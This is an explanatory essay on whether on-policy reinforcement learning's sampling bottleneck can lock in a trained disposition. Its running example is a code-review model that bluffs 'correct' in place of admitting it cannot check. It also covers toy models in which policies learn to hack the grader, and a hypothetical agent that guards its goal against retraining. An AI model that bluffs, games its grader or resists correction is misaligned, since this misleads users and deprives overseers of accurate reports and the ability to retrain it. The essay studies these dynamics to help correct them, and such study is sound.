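# Can narrowed sampling alone lock in a trained goal while the model's representations stay plastic?

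## What does it mean for narrowed sampling to lock in a goal?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a grader scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make outputs with good scores more likely. Developers of large language models usually apply it after the model has learned to predict text and has gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given example answers. Much of this reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning that the current version of the model generates the outputs being scored.

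If training has made one behaviour dominant, the model rarely produces anything else, so there is rarely anything else to reward. A bad habit might then persist even though the model is still capable of behaving better. The sampling bottleneck is this dependence of learning on what the model happens to produce. The question here is whether it alone can make a trained disposition impossible to change in practice. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, whatever produces it inside the model. A goal is one possible cause, but when two motives lead to the same answer, a reward that scores only outputs is the same for both.

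### The on-policy loop

Suppose someone asks a code-review model whether a function is correct, and no available test can settle this. The trainers want the model to admit that it cannot check, but it has learned to answer "correct" confidently nearly every time. In the rest of this discussion, "the alternative" means that admission, the behaviour that the trainers want and the model now rarely shows.

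Such a habit is easy to teach by accident. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, point out that tests can show that a program is wrong but never that it is right. Training that can check the verdict "correct" only by running tests will therefore reward a model for bluffing with that verdict on every faulty program the tests miss.

Training proceeds in a fixed order. It begins with a prompt, here the function and the question. The model, regarded as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt, is called the policy, and the algorithm draws several outputs from it. Each is a rollout. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the rollouts for one prompt form a group, often of eight or more. A grader gives each rollout a reward. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward to get the rollout's advantage (standard GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards in the group).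 Last comes the update, which in its simplest form moves the weights θ in the direction

Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x),

where x is the prompt, yᵢ a rollout, Aᵢ its advantage and π the policy. Rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The next group comes from the changed policy, and the loop starts again.

Suppose that k of the n rollouts in a group end with the verdict "correct" and receive reward b, while the other n − k end with an admission that the model cannot check and receive reward a. Each admission then has an advantage of (k/n)(a − b), and each confident verdict has an advantage of ((n − k)/n)(b − a). Bottman and Oblomkov derive the same expressions for their own task. If the trainers have corrected the reward so that an admission receives 1 and unfounded confidence receives 0, then in a group of eight with one admission, that admission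 has an advantage of 0.875 and each of the others has −0.125. If all eight rollouts end with "correct", every advantage is zero, so the corrected reward does not change the weights.

### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in full, the argument for lock-in runs as follows.

1. On-policy reinforcement learning computes its updates only from outputs that the current policy has sampled.
2. Earlier training has made the alternative so rare that the policy almost never samples it.
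3. The developers go on training on-policy, with the same kind of prompt and no examples from outside.
4. Therefore the alternative almost never earns a reward, and the disposition stays.

Updates come only from sampled outputs. This follows from the formula above, which has no term for an answer that wasn't sampled. For this reason, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as local improvement, a change of behaviour in the states the current model visits. But the premise is weaker than it looks, because all outputs share the same weights, so an update computed on one answer can shift the probability of another.

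In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles. In these puzzles, a familiar tool such as a key usually opens an obstacle, but a player who has seen the key fail twice does better to try the other tool. In one run, the model never tried the other tool on one of the nine rules under test. Its tendency to switch tools on that rule still rose by 93 percentage points, because training on the other rules had given it a general habit of switching.

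Spillover can also work against the alternative, because rewarding the answer "correct" on correct programs makes it more common on incorrect programs too. In one of the models that Bottman and Oblomkov trained on a logic task built to mimic the code problem, an update at the start of training moved the verdict on every item almost equally.

Whether the alternative has become rare has to be measured, and the answer will differ between models and prompts. There is evidence that training can make it rarer. In experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, none of 90 reinforcement-learning runs learned the useful switch when the pre-training text showed it in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions. Those runs also cut the switch's small initial probability by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept working most of the time and kept earning reward. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025)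 reports a related effect across problems, in which on-policy sampling disproportionately reinforces the problems a model can already solve, at the expense of others.

Continuing with on-policy training alone is the developer's choice. SFT followed by reinforcement learning is a standard pipeline, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *When RL Fails after SFT*, so most developers can already show a model examples it did not produce. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, concludes that on-policy learning alone does not reliably introduce useful behaviour that the model almost never produces, and that earlier stages using off-policy data (outputs from a person, another model or an older checkpoint) can bring such behaviour within reach. The argument's conclusion therefore holds only if the developer chooses not to use such data, or if using it fails.

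### The 2022 exchange on reward and exploration

An early version of this reasoning appears in Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner considered the narrower question of whether a trained agent would come to value reward for its own sake, and he thought it would not. On his account, reward strengthens whatever the agent was doing and computing when the reward arrived, so an agent that has never acted for the sake of reward has had no such motive strengthened. He thought we should picture trained agents as "executing behaviors downstream of past reinforcement".

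Turner also points out that the theorems guaranteeing convergence to the best policy assume, roughly, that the agent's algorithm takes account of every action, however remote. His example is a drug that would be enormously rewarding but is on the other side of the world. A procedure that computes the value of every state will eventually send the agent to fetch the drug, but a real agent that never tries it will not go.

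One commenter agreed that gradient descent does not find optimal policies, but argued that if one policy scores better than another, that is still a strong reason to expect training to find it, because deep reinforcement learning uses gradient descent to find policies that achieve a lot of reward. The commenter also doubted that a lack of exploration was the real obstacle.

Turner answered with the example of an agent that has always earned a reward of 1 for raspberries and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent explores on-policy, it could stay out of the maze, so training would never overwrite its preference for raspberries. Another commenter objected that if the agent could foresee how the blueberry would change it, it could also foresee the reward and would go and get it.

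The raspberry agent protects its goal on purpose. The sampling bottleneck only requires the better action to be rare and doesn't depend on the agent's foresight, so it is a more modest claim and easier to test.

### Whether the alternative would earn more

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the alternative, if the model sampled it, would earn more reward than the dominant behaviour or the same amount.

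If the grader marks down unfounded confidence, an admission earns more reward. Every group that contains both answers then pushes towards the admission, and the only obstacle is that such groups are rare. The reply to Turner is strong in this higher-reward case. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, published in 2026, analyses a policy with three possible actions. One is doing a task faithfully, which has an average reward of 0.8 because the model can solve only 80 per cent of the tasks. Another is cheating the grader, which always works and earns 1. A policy that starts with cheating very rare learns the faithful solution first, then switches to cheating with enough further training. In the idealised version of the model, with exact gradients and unlimited time, the policy always ends at the action with the highest reward.

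If training for long enough can bring back a rare honest answer that earns more reward, the same mathematics implies that it can also bring out a rare dishonest answer that does.

If the grader gives the admission and the confident verdict the same mark, a group containing only those two answers has zero advantages, and the policy doesn't change. If the group also includes a worse answer, such as an unreadable one, both good answers have the same positive advantage. The more common one still gains more, because its update also scales with how often the policy samples it. Geodesic proves that, under exact gradients, the ratio between the likelier and the less likely of two equally good actions then keeps rising. More training therefore makes the imbalance worse, and replies that appeal to higher-reward policies don't apply, because there is no higher reward to find.

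A behaviour may also persist because the alternative earns less reward, which should not count as lock-in. When honesty collapsed in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, bluffing earned more reward on average than an honest attempt at the start of training, so the reward itself reinforced bluffing in groups containing both. In their school mathematics test, "I don't know" earned a guaranteed reward, and honesty collapsed into false claims of ignorance. To show that the sampling bottleneck is responsible for a habit, an experimenter has to correct the reward first and then see whether the habit remains.

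### Strict and practical lock-in

A goal can be locked in strictly or practically. Strict lock-in means the alternative has no chance of returning, however long training continues. Practical lock-in means the alternative could return in principle, but not with a stated set of methods and a realistic training budget.

Whether a rare answer appears in training depends on the sampling budget. If the code reviewer admits ignorance once in 1,000 answers, about one in 125 groups of eight answers will contain an admission, and a run of 10,000 groups will contain about 80 such groups. At one admission in a million answers, the same run would contain 0.08 such groups on average. *MInTRL* (2026) makes the general point that, with a finite number of rollouts, on-policy training behaves as though reward existed only for the outputs that the policy samples. The unsampled outputs still have some probability,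 and more of them would appear with a larger budget.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues showed how much a verdict of lock-in can depend on the training budget. At a frequency of 1 in 232, no run learned the switch within the original budget of 102,400 attempts, even though switching earned more reward than persisting with the key. When they gave the runs four or eight times that budget, 15 of 20 learned it. Anyone who had stopped at the original budget would have concluded that the behaviour was undiscoverable. Their models had at most 85 million parameters and were trained in a synthetic world, so the multiples will not carry over to a large model, but I see no reason why the dependence on budget should disappear.

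The set of methods matters as much as the budget. In *Prompt Driven Exploration*, Jiang, Marangola and colleagues (2026) worked with a robot policy that had no observed success when told to "close the microwave". The same policy, with the same weights, sometimes succeeded when told to push on the door until it shut, which gave training a behaviour to reward. A claim of practical lock-in is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both the budget and the methods.

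### Two tests of plasticity

The lock-in argument is interesting only if the model could have learned a different habit. If the weights have become hard to change, or the model can no longer tell a checkable claim from an uncheckable one, that would explain more simply why the habit persists. Representations count as plastic here if they pass two tests.

One test is whether the distinction that the alternative needs can still be read from the model's internal activations, usually with a probe, a simple classifier trained on them. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe before reinforcement learning began, on the version of their logic task with shorter proofs, and applied it unchanged to ten models whose honesty had collapsed. The probe still ranked a derivable statement against an underivable one correctly 92 to 99 per cent of the time, so the activations still carried a difference that the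 models had stopped reporting.

The other test is whether training can still teach the model to act on the distinction. Passing the probe test does not settle this, because a probe is added from outside the model and its success shows only that the information is present at some layer. Later layers may not use that information, and training may or may not be able to connect it to the answer.

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) define plasticity loss as a decline in how much a model can improve on a new target under a fixed training budget. They trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on a repeating cycle of eight languages and periodically tested how quickly a copy of each model could learn Vietnamese. Models of every size eventually learned it more slowly, though the larger ones slowed down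 later. The copies were trained directly on Vietnamese text, so a shortage of samples cannot explain the slowdown.

A test that uses reinforcement learning itself is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues compared a model after 2 passes through its supervised data with the same model after 32. The heavily trained version gained less from later reinforcement learning, which they describe as lost plasticity. Its outputs were also far less varied, with an entropy (a measure of randomness) of 0.024 against 0.184, so narrow sampling may account for part of the failure, though probably not all of it. A shortage of mixed groups alone should make the gradients small, but the heavily trained model had larger gradients than the lightly trained one, while its weights moved less.

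For the code reviewer, the second test should therefore train the model on written examples of the admission and measure how much training it needs before it gives that answer on new programs. If the test waited for the model to sample the admission itself, narrowed sampling would affect the result, even though the test is meant to check whether anything else is wrong.

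## Why does reinforcement learning barely move a behaviour it rarely samples?

Suppose the trainers have corrected the code reviewer's reward, so that it now gets more reward for admitting it cannot check than for bluffing. If we treat the model as choosing between those two behaviours, we can calculate exactly how strongly training pushes it towards admitting.

### The push on a rare behaviour

A language model gives each option a score, its logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. If the admission has logit u and the confident verdict has logit v, the probability of an admission is

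p = eᵘ / (eᵘ + eᵛ).

An admission earns reward a and a verdict earns b, so the average reward is pa + (1 − p)b. Raising u slightly changes p at the rate p(1 − p), and the average reward therefore changes at the rate

p(1 − p)(a − b).

This is the expected push on the admission's logit. It is a quarter of the reward gap, a − b, when the two behaviours are equally likely, but only about a millionth of the gap when the model admits ignorance once in a million answers.

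The factor p appears because the reward can only reinforce admissions that the policy samples. The gradient of a sampled answer's log-probability with respect to u is 1 − p for an admission and −p for a verdict. These average to zero across samples, since p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0, so subtracting the same constant from every reward leaves the expected push unchanged. Subtracting b gives verdicts zero reward, so they contribute nothing. Each admission contributes (1 − p)Δ, and a fraction p of the samples are admissions, so the expected push is p(1 − p)Δ, which is small when admissions are rare.

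*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the formula for any number of actions. The gradient for an action's logit is the action's probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward.

### How often a group contains both behaviours

GRPO estimates this push from groups of rollouts. A group of eight contains both behaviours with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, or about 8p when p is small. Only these mixed groups produce an update, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves for pass/fail rewards. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the developer must still generate and grade every rollout in the other groups.

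If each training step uses 256 prompts, all of them programs where the reviewer should admit it doesn't know, a step contains about 2,048p mixed groups on average. At p = 10⁻⁴, a mixed group appears about once every 5 steps, and at p = 10⁻⁶, about once every 490.

Larger groups raise the chance of a mixed group roughly in proportion to their size, but they also take proportionally more compute. In *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small models on one mathematics problem at a time. With one rollout per round, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model needed around 200 rounds to solve its problem reliably. With four rollouts per round, it needed around 100 rounds, which meant twice as many rollouts in total.

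Another common approach, dynamic sampling, discards groups whose rollouts all get the same reward and keeps sampling until the remaining groups fill the batch. At p = 10⁻⁶, filling a batch of 256 groups this way would take about 256 million rollouts.

Standard GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of rewards within the group. When the gap is 1, this raises the advantage of a lone admission among eight rollouts from 0.875 to about 2.65, but it doesn't make such groups more frequent. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that, for pass/fail rewards, the size of a prompt's GRPO gradient is at most a constant times this standard deviation. In a group of eight, the standard deviation is either zero or at least about a third of the gap. As p falls, the sampled updates therefore become rarer but stay large.

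### How long the behaviour takes to escape

Now suppose that training could follow the expected gradient exactly. With step size η, each update raises u by ηp(1 − p)Δ and lowers v by the same amount. While p is small, this adds about 2ηΔp² to p, or equivalently takes about 2ηΔ off 1/p. The admission therefore becomes common after about

1 / (2ηpΔ)

updates. With a step size of 0.1, a gap of 1 and p = 10⁻⁶, that is about 5 million updates.

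| Starting probability of the admission | Average wait for a mixed group (256 prompts, 8 rollouts each) | Expected-gradient updates until both behaviours are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 5 steps | 50,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 490 steps | 5 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 490,000 steps | 5 billion |

Half of the escape time passes before the probability p doubles. If p starts at 10⁻⁶, 90 per cent of the escape time passes before it reaches 10⁻⁵. The training curve would look almost flat for most of the run and then change rapidly.

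The step size of 0.1 applies to logits and isn't comparable with a language model's learning rate, which applies to weights. Hu and colleagues' experiment gives a rough conversion. Their Llama model went from solving a problem about a tenth of the time to solving it nearly always in around 200 rounds, and fitting the two-behaviour formula to that rise gives an effective step size close to 0.1. Training took around 400 rounds on problems that the models initially solved less than 5 per cent of the time. The slowdown is consistent with an escape time proportional to 1/p, but the problems were different and the initial success rates were all far above one in a million.

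### Missing samples and small gradients

Training can fail because the policy never samples the alternative behaviour, or because the expected gradient is tiny even when computed exactly. The two problems usually occur together because both come from a small p, the probability of sampling the alternative, but a method can fix one without fixing the other.

Natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update to allow for the shape of the softmax, fixes the small gradient but not the lack of samples. In the two-behaviour model, the rescaling removes the factor p(1 − p), so the admission's logit rises by ηΔ relative to the other behaviour's at every update. Starting from p = 10⁻⁶ with a step size of 0.1, the admission would become as likely as the other behaviour after about 140 updates instead of 5 million. But this calculation uses the admission's reward, which can't be estimated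 from a policy that has never sampled an admission.

The gradient stays small even after the model samples the alternative for the first time. At p = 10⁻⁶, the first mixed group arrives after about 490 steps on average. Its contribution is averaged over the 2,048 rollouts in the batch, so with a step size of 0.1 and advantages not divided by the spread, it raises p by less than 0.01% of its value.

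Punishing the dominant behaviour doesn't increase the expected push towards the rare one, even though the policy samples the dominant behaviour all the time. Suppose the trainers give a bluff −1 and an admission 0, where before they gave 0 and 1. This subtracts 1 from every reward, so the gap is still 1 and the expected push is still p(1 − p). Only the size and frequency of the updates change. Before, the push came as a large update on the one rollout in a million that was an admission. Now every bluff adds a tiny amount, about p, to the admission's logit.

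*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) explains that GRPO subtracts the group's average reward to reduce the variance of the updates. If all eight responses in a group are bluffs and receive the same penalty, each has an advantage of zero, so the penalty doesn't push the policy away from bluffing. A harsher penalty would widen the reward gap between bluffing and not bluffing, and in plain policy gradient it would proportionally shorten the time needed to escape bluffing. Standard GRPO cancels this effect by dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

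Punishment can work less well in practice than the expected gradient suggests. When Hu and colleagues replaced rewards of 0 and 1 with −1 and 0 and used no baseline, their models failed to learn a problem they had learned with the original rewards. One possible reason is that a language model has far more than two possible outputs. Penalising a sampled wrong answer raises the logits of all the others in proportion to their probability, so other common answers gain the most, and these may be wrong too.

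Getting a useful gradient from a group of failures requires information that the reward doesn't contain. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, rank failed rollouts by how much of the model's uncertainty came early in the answer, and penalise them unequally. They chose this measure because when the model was about to solve a problem, its failed rollouts tended to show more uncertainty near the beginning.

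### A bound for real language models

The two-behaviour model is a simplification, but Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a related result for models that produce text token by token, a token being a word or part of one. For any input x, the expected gradient of the reward satisfies

‖gradient for x‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · STD(x)^(2/3),

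where L is the length of the output, γ measures how strongly the model's logits respond to changes in its weights, and STD(x) is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own outputs for x. If nearly all of those outputs earn the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, however low that reward is.

The gradient can vanish even when the outputs are worded differently. If the code reviewer expressed its unfounded confidence in a thousand different ways and every version received the same reward, the algorithm would have no difference in reward to learn from.

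The theorem guarantees that the gradient vanishes as the reward's standard deviation does, but with only two behaviours it can vanish much faster than the theorem requires. At p = 10⁻⁶ and a reward gap of 1, the standard deviation is 0.001, and raising it to the power 2/3, as the bound does, gives 0.01. The actual gradient on the logit is about 10⁻⁶.

Razin and colleagues tested whether a small expected gradient slows reinforcement learning even when sampling is not a limitation. They used image and text classification, where the labels are few enough to compute the expected gradient exactly. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels for every example. They then rewarded only one label per example, and for some examples this was a label the model had not learned to give. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those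 examples in a reasonable time. Supervised training on the same labels succeeded quickly.

They also proved that, for linear models with unrelated inputs and a small learning rate, reinforcement learning needs time at least proportional to 1/STD². In the two-behaviour model, STD² is about pΔ², which agrees with an escape time that grows as 1/p. Supervised training needs time at most proportional to ln(1/STD), because each example of the admission pushes the admission's logit up by 1 − p, however rarely the model produces it. With p = 10⁻⁶ and a step size of 0.1, about 75 supervised updates would have the same effect as 5 million reinforcement learning updates.

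### How common such inputs are

Razin and colleagues looked for affected inputs in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5-base, models from 2019 and 2020. Three of the datasets contained many inputs whose reward was low and hardly varied. On two of these three, which involve answering questions about stories and describing tables, inputs with more varied rewards at the start tended to change more in reward under reinforcement learning, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.46. Under supervised training the correlations were 0.05 and 0.16. The models often continued the input text instead of attempting the task. Later models trained to follow instructions are much less likely to do this, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

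*Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes more recent reinforcement learning on a model at the hundred-billion-parameter scale. It reports that about 5 per cent of groups still had equal rewards, and so gave no signal, even after several changes designed to prevent this. Such counts combine prompts that the model always gets right with prompts that it always gets wrong, and only the latter matter for lock-in. The counts also depend on the training problems, which developers choose for their usefulness, so they don't show how often a trained disposition has crowded out an alternative.

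Even a long run of failures is weak evidence of how rare the alternative is. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 mathematics problems on which a 1.5-billion-parameter model had either succeeded in all of 512 rollouts or failed in all of them. When the model was trained on these problems, the advantages vanished, and the main remaining influence was a penalty for drifting from the original model. But 512 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as about 0.6 per cent or as low as one in a billion. By the escape formula, with a step size of 0.1 and a gap of 1, escape would take fewer than 1,000 updates at the first rate and 5 billion at the second.

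Apparent breakthroughs are just as ambiguous. Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 fixed mathematics problems, then continued twice from the same checkpoint, changing only the random sampling. They counted a problem as solved if any of 64 rollouts succeeded. In one continuation, an average of 120 problems went from unsolved to solved and 116 went from solved to unsolved. In the other, the averages were 118 and 103. Much of this movement could be chance, although Zhu and colleagues describe progress on hard problems as a sudden jump, which the escape formula would predict. A problem that the model solves 1 per cent of the time will produce at least one success in 64 attempts about 47 per cent of the time without any learning.

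### Slow convergence with more than two actions

With exact gradients, softmax policy gradient eventually reaches the best action, as it did in Geodesic's toy model. Mei and colleagues proved that the shortfall in average reward after t updates is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the best action's lowest probability during training. This rules out strict lock-in in their setting, but the bound is extremely weak when c is small. If c is one in a million, the bound is uninformative for the first trillion updates. It greatly overstates the wait in the two-behaviour model, where the escape time grows only as 1/p.

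A third action can make the wait longer. In an example from Mei and colleagues, three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The second-best action starts with five times the probability of the best one, and its logit rises more than four times as fast. The policy therefore moves towards the second-best action first, and the probability of the best one falls. The remaining reward gap is only 0.1, and the policy needs more than 7,000 exact updates to move away from the second-best action. If the top two actions swap starting probabilities, the policy is close to the best one after 100 updates.

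For the code reviewer, the second-best action might be a vague answer such as "this looks fine, but test it". If the grader gives that answer almost full marks, the vague answer could replace the bluff long before a plain admission becomes common.

Learning can be slower still in tasks with several steps, even when no action starts out rare. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed a chain of situations with at most three actions in each. The policy started with equal probabilities for all actions in each situation and used exact gradients, but learning at each main stage took at least about the time needed two stages earlier, raised to the power 1.5. The total time grows faster than exponentially with how far ahead the policy must look. This is a deliberately constructed worst case, and it doesn't show that ordinary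 language tasks have the same structure.

Natural policy gradient avoids this slowdown, and Li and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why PPO, a widely used related algorithm, works well in practice. PPO can still produce small gradients when training language models, though. Razin and colleagues proved that its expected gradient also vanishes at the start of each round of updates when the rewards hardly vary.

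### What the two-behaviour model leaves out

In the model, the admission's logit changes only when training uses the prompt in question, but in a language model, training on other prompts can also move p. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) reused search questions whose sampled answers had earlier all earned the same reward. By the end of training, three quarters of the groups with a usable signal came from such questions, about half of which had previously been too hard. For those harder questions, something else evidently moved p, contrary to the escape formula's assumption, although some may only have had better luck in the second draw.

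All the prompts in a batch also update the same weights, so a prompt with a tiny gradient has little influence next to prompts with large ones. Adam, the optimizer that Razin and colleagues used, doesn't correct this because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch rather than each prompt's gradient.

The simplified model also treats each answer as a single choice, while a language model builds it one token at a time. In the formulas, p is the total probability of every answer the grader would accept as an admission, so a thousand wordings with a probability of one in a billion each add up to one in a million. An admission might instead need three unlikely reasoning steps, each with a probability of 1 per cent, which also makes p one in a million. If training on another task made one of those steps routine, p would rise to one in 10,000, and the escape time would fall from 5 million updates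 to 50,000.

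## Can training make an alternative so rare that it never returns?

The escape-time formula takes the alternative's probability as given, but training can lower that probability before the alternative has received any reward. An update that makes the dominant answer more likely makes other answers less likely. The next batch then contains fewer of them, so they contribute even less to the following update. Whether this feedback can remove an alternative permanently depends on how the rewards compare and on how strongly each sampled answer shifts the policy.

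### Two equally good answers

Geodesic's three-action toy model shows this feedback in its simplest form. Actions A and B both earn the top reward r, while action C earns less. For the code reviewer, A could be the confident verdict, B an admission and C an unreadable answer.

Under exact gradients, each action's logit θ rises at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage. A and B share the advantage r − r̄, where r̄ is the policy's average reward. Under softmax, the log of the ratio between two probabilities is the difference between their logits:

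log(π_A / π_B) = θ_A − θ_B.

This log-ratio therefore changes at the rate

(π_A − π_B)(r − r̄).

The second factor is positive as long as the policy gives C any probability, because the average reward is then below r. The first factor is positive if A starts ahead. The ratio therefore rises, which keeps A ahead and the first factor positive, so the ratio never falls and B never catches up.

In the same equations, with very small steps, e^(−θ_B) − e^(−θ_A) and the sum of the three logits both stay constant throughout training. If A starts at 20 per cent, B at 10 and C at 70, both good answers gain at first, but B peaks at about 17 per cent and then declines. By the time C is down to 1 per cent, A has about 92.5 per cent and B about 6.5, so A's lead over B, initially 2 to 1, has become 14 to 1. The size of C's reward affects only how long this takes.

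The reward does not bring B back. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that once a policy gives all its probability to correct answers, the gradient is zero however that probability is divided among them. A model that always repeats one correct answer scores the same as a model that gives a hundred different correct answers equally often.

### A better answer that starts behind

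In Geodesic's example, faithful solutions get a reward of 0.8 and hacks get 1. What the policy learns first depends on how likely each is at the start. If they are equally likely, the policy moves to the hack. If it starts with 9 per cent faithful solutions, 1 per cent hacks and 90 per cent failures, which get no reward, the average reward is 0.082 and the faithful solution's logit rises about seven times as fast as the hack's.

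That advantage disappears as the model improves. When almost no failures remain, the average reward is slightly above 0.8, so faithful solutions have a negative advantage and hacks have a positive one. If hacks then have a probability of 1 in 1,000, the escape-time formula with a step size of 0.1 gives about 25,000 updates before they become common. A developer who stopped after 5,000 updates would see a hack in about 1 in 800 answers and might conclude that the model had learned to do the task properly.

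With exact gradients, an alternative that earns more reward returns after a delay, but one that earns only the same reward never recovers once it falls behind. A corrected grader must therefore reward the code reviewer more for an admission than for a bluff.

### What sampling adds

Exact gradients preserve a perfect tie between A and B, because π_A − π_B is zero, but updates computed from samples break it. When Geodesic ran sampled updates from a symmetrical start, the final mixture of the two good actions varied between runs, and it varied more with small batches and large steps. In the version with the hack, some starting policies that stayed faithful under a given number of exact updates ended up hacking in some sampled runs, because those runs happened to produce a hack early.

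Lochab and colleagues saw the same thing with GRPO on a small softmax policy with three correct outputs. When all outputs started out equally likely, training settled on whichever correct one the early batches happened to contain most often. When one correct answer starts ahead, they prove that the expected change in the log-ratio at each update is

η · A⁺ · K · (π₁ − π₂),

where η is the learning rate, K the group size and A⁺ the advantage that all correct answers share. This is Geodesic's result with sampled groups in place of exact gradients.

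Lochab and colleagues describe the last stage of this process as irreversible because an answer with a probability far below 1/K will seldom appear in a group. But if that probability stopped falling, the answer would eventually appear, so the lock-in is only practical. For strict lock-in, the probability would have to shrink so quickly that the answer might never appear, even in an endless run.

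### When an endless run can miss the alternative

Suppose each update uses one sample, and pₜ is the alternative's probability at update t if it has not been sampled before. The chance of never sampling it is then the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…. If pₜ shrinks like 1/t, this product is zero, so the alternative is certain to appear eventually. If pₜ shrinks exponentially, the product stays above zero, so some runs will never produce the alternative.

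Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, built a test for algorithms on this idea. Imagine that the policy happens to sample the same action a at every update. The committal rate measures how fast the algorithm then abandons everything else. It is the largest α for which

t^α · [1 − π_t(a)]

stays bounded as t grows (strictly, the supremum of such α). They prove that an algorithm can be certain of reaching the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action. A low rate isn't sufficient, since an algorithm that never changed the policy would have a rate of zero and learn nothing.

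Plain softmax policy gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1, while natural policy gradient estimated from samples has an infinite rate. Natural policy gradient divides the sampled action's reward by the action's probability and adds the result to the action's logit. Each repetition therefore raises the logit by at least a fixed amount and cuts the odds of choosing any other action by at least a fixed factor.

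The difference is large even in a small example. Suppose a bluff earns a reward of 0.5, and an admission earns more but starts with a probability of 1 per cent. Both algorithms use a step size of 0.1 and no baseline. Under plain policy gradient, the admission's probability after t updates on bluffs alone is about 1/(100 + 0.1t), and the chance that the first 1,000 updates include no admission is about 1 in 1,000. Under sampled natural policy gradient, each bluff multiplies the admission's odds by about 0.95, and the chance that an admission never appears is about 80 per cent.

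In general, Mei and colleagues prove that plain softmax policy gradient converges to the best action in probability, so the chance of falling short by any given margin tends to zero. Sampled natural policy gradient has a positive probability of settling permanently on any action, even the worst. With exact gradients the ranking reverses, because natural policy gradient then converges exponentially faster. Mei and colleagues also prove that this trade-off holds for a broad class of algorithms that learn about actions only by sampling them. Such an algorithm can either be guaranteed to reach the best action, at a rate no faster than 1/t, or converge faster with some chance of settling on the wrong one.

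One remedy they offer is to run the fast algorithm several times and keep the best result. This works when each run has a fair chance of success. If the runs start from a checkpoint where the admission's probability has already fallen to one in a million, then by the arithmetic above, each run has only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of ever sampling an admission.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, had already demonstrated the problem with just two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. They ran natural policy gradient 100 times at each of three step sizes, for 200 updates a run. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5, 14 and 22 per cent of runs converged on the zero-reward action. This happened because they had set the baseline to −1. Subtracting −1 turns a reward of 0 into an advantage of +1, so the zero-reward action became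 more likely every time the policy sampled it. With any fixed baseline between 0 and 1, sampling either action moves the policy towards the better one.

Chung and colleagues trained policies on three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and some runs settled permanently on the second-best action. They had chosen the baseline that minimises the variance of the updates, a standard aim in the field. That baseline can lie below 0.7, in which case the second-best action becomes more likely each time the policy samples it.

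### How far this carries to PPO and GRPO

Mei and colleagues treat natural policy gradient as the prototype for PPO and suggest that this is why practitioners so often need several random seeds to get one good run. One weakness of the analogy is that permanent failure requires the dominant action to keep being reinforced when sampled, which a good baseline prevents. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that sampled natural policy gradient reaches the best action with probability 1, from any starting policy, if it subtracts the policy's own expected reward. When admissions are rare, that expected reward is just above the reward for a bluff, so a bluff has a slightly negative advantage and sampling it no longer reinforces it.

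GRPO's group average has much the same effect, and GRPO doesn't divide the reward by the answer's probability. If every answer in a group is a bluff, the admission's probability stays the same, so a long enough run will sample an admission. The failure theorem therefore gives little reason to expect strict lock-in from GRPO. But these proofs don't rule it out, because none of them covers GRPO as developers use it on language models, with clipping, several updates per batch and one network shared by all prompts. Mei and colleagues leave open how PPO-style updates affect sampled training.

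Their results also assume that an action earns exactly the same reward every time, which they call a significant limitation. Real graders make mistakes, and if the reviewer produces one admission in 1,000 groups and the grader wrongly marks it down, the only update that involves an admission makes admissions less likely. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* allows for noisy rewards, but its proof uses a step size that depends on the true expected rewards, which trainers don't know.

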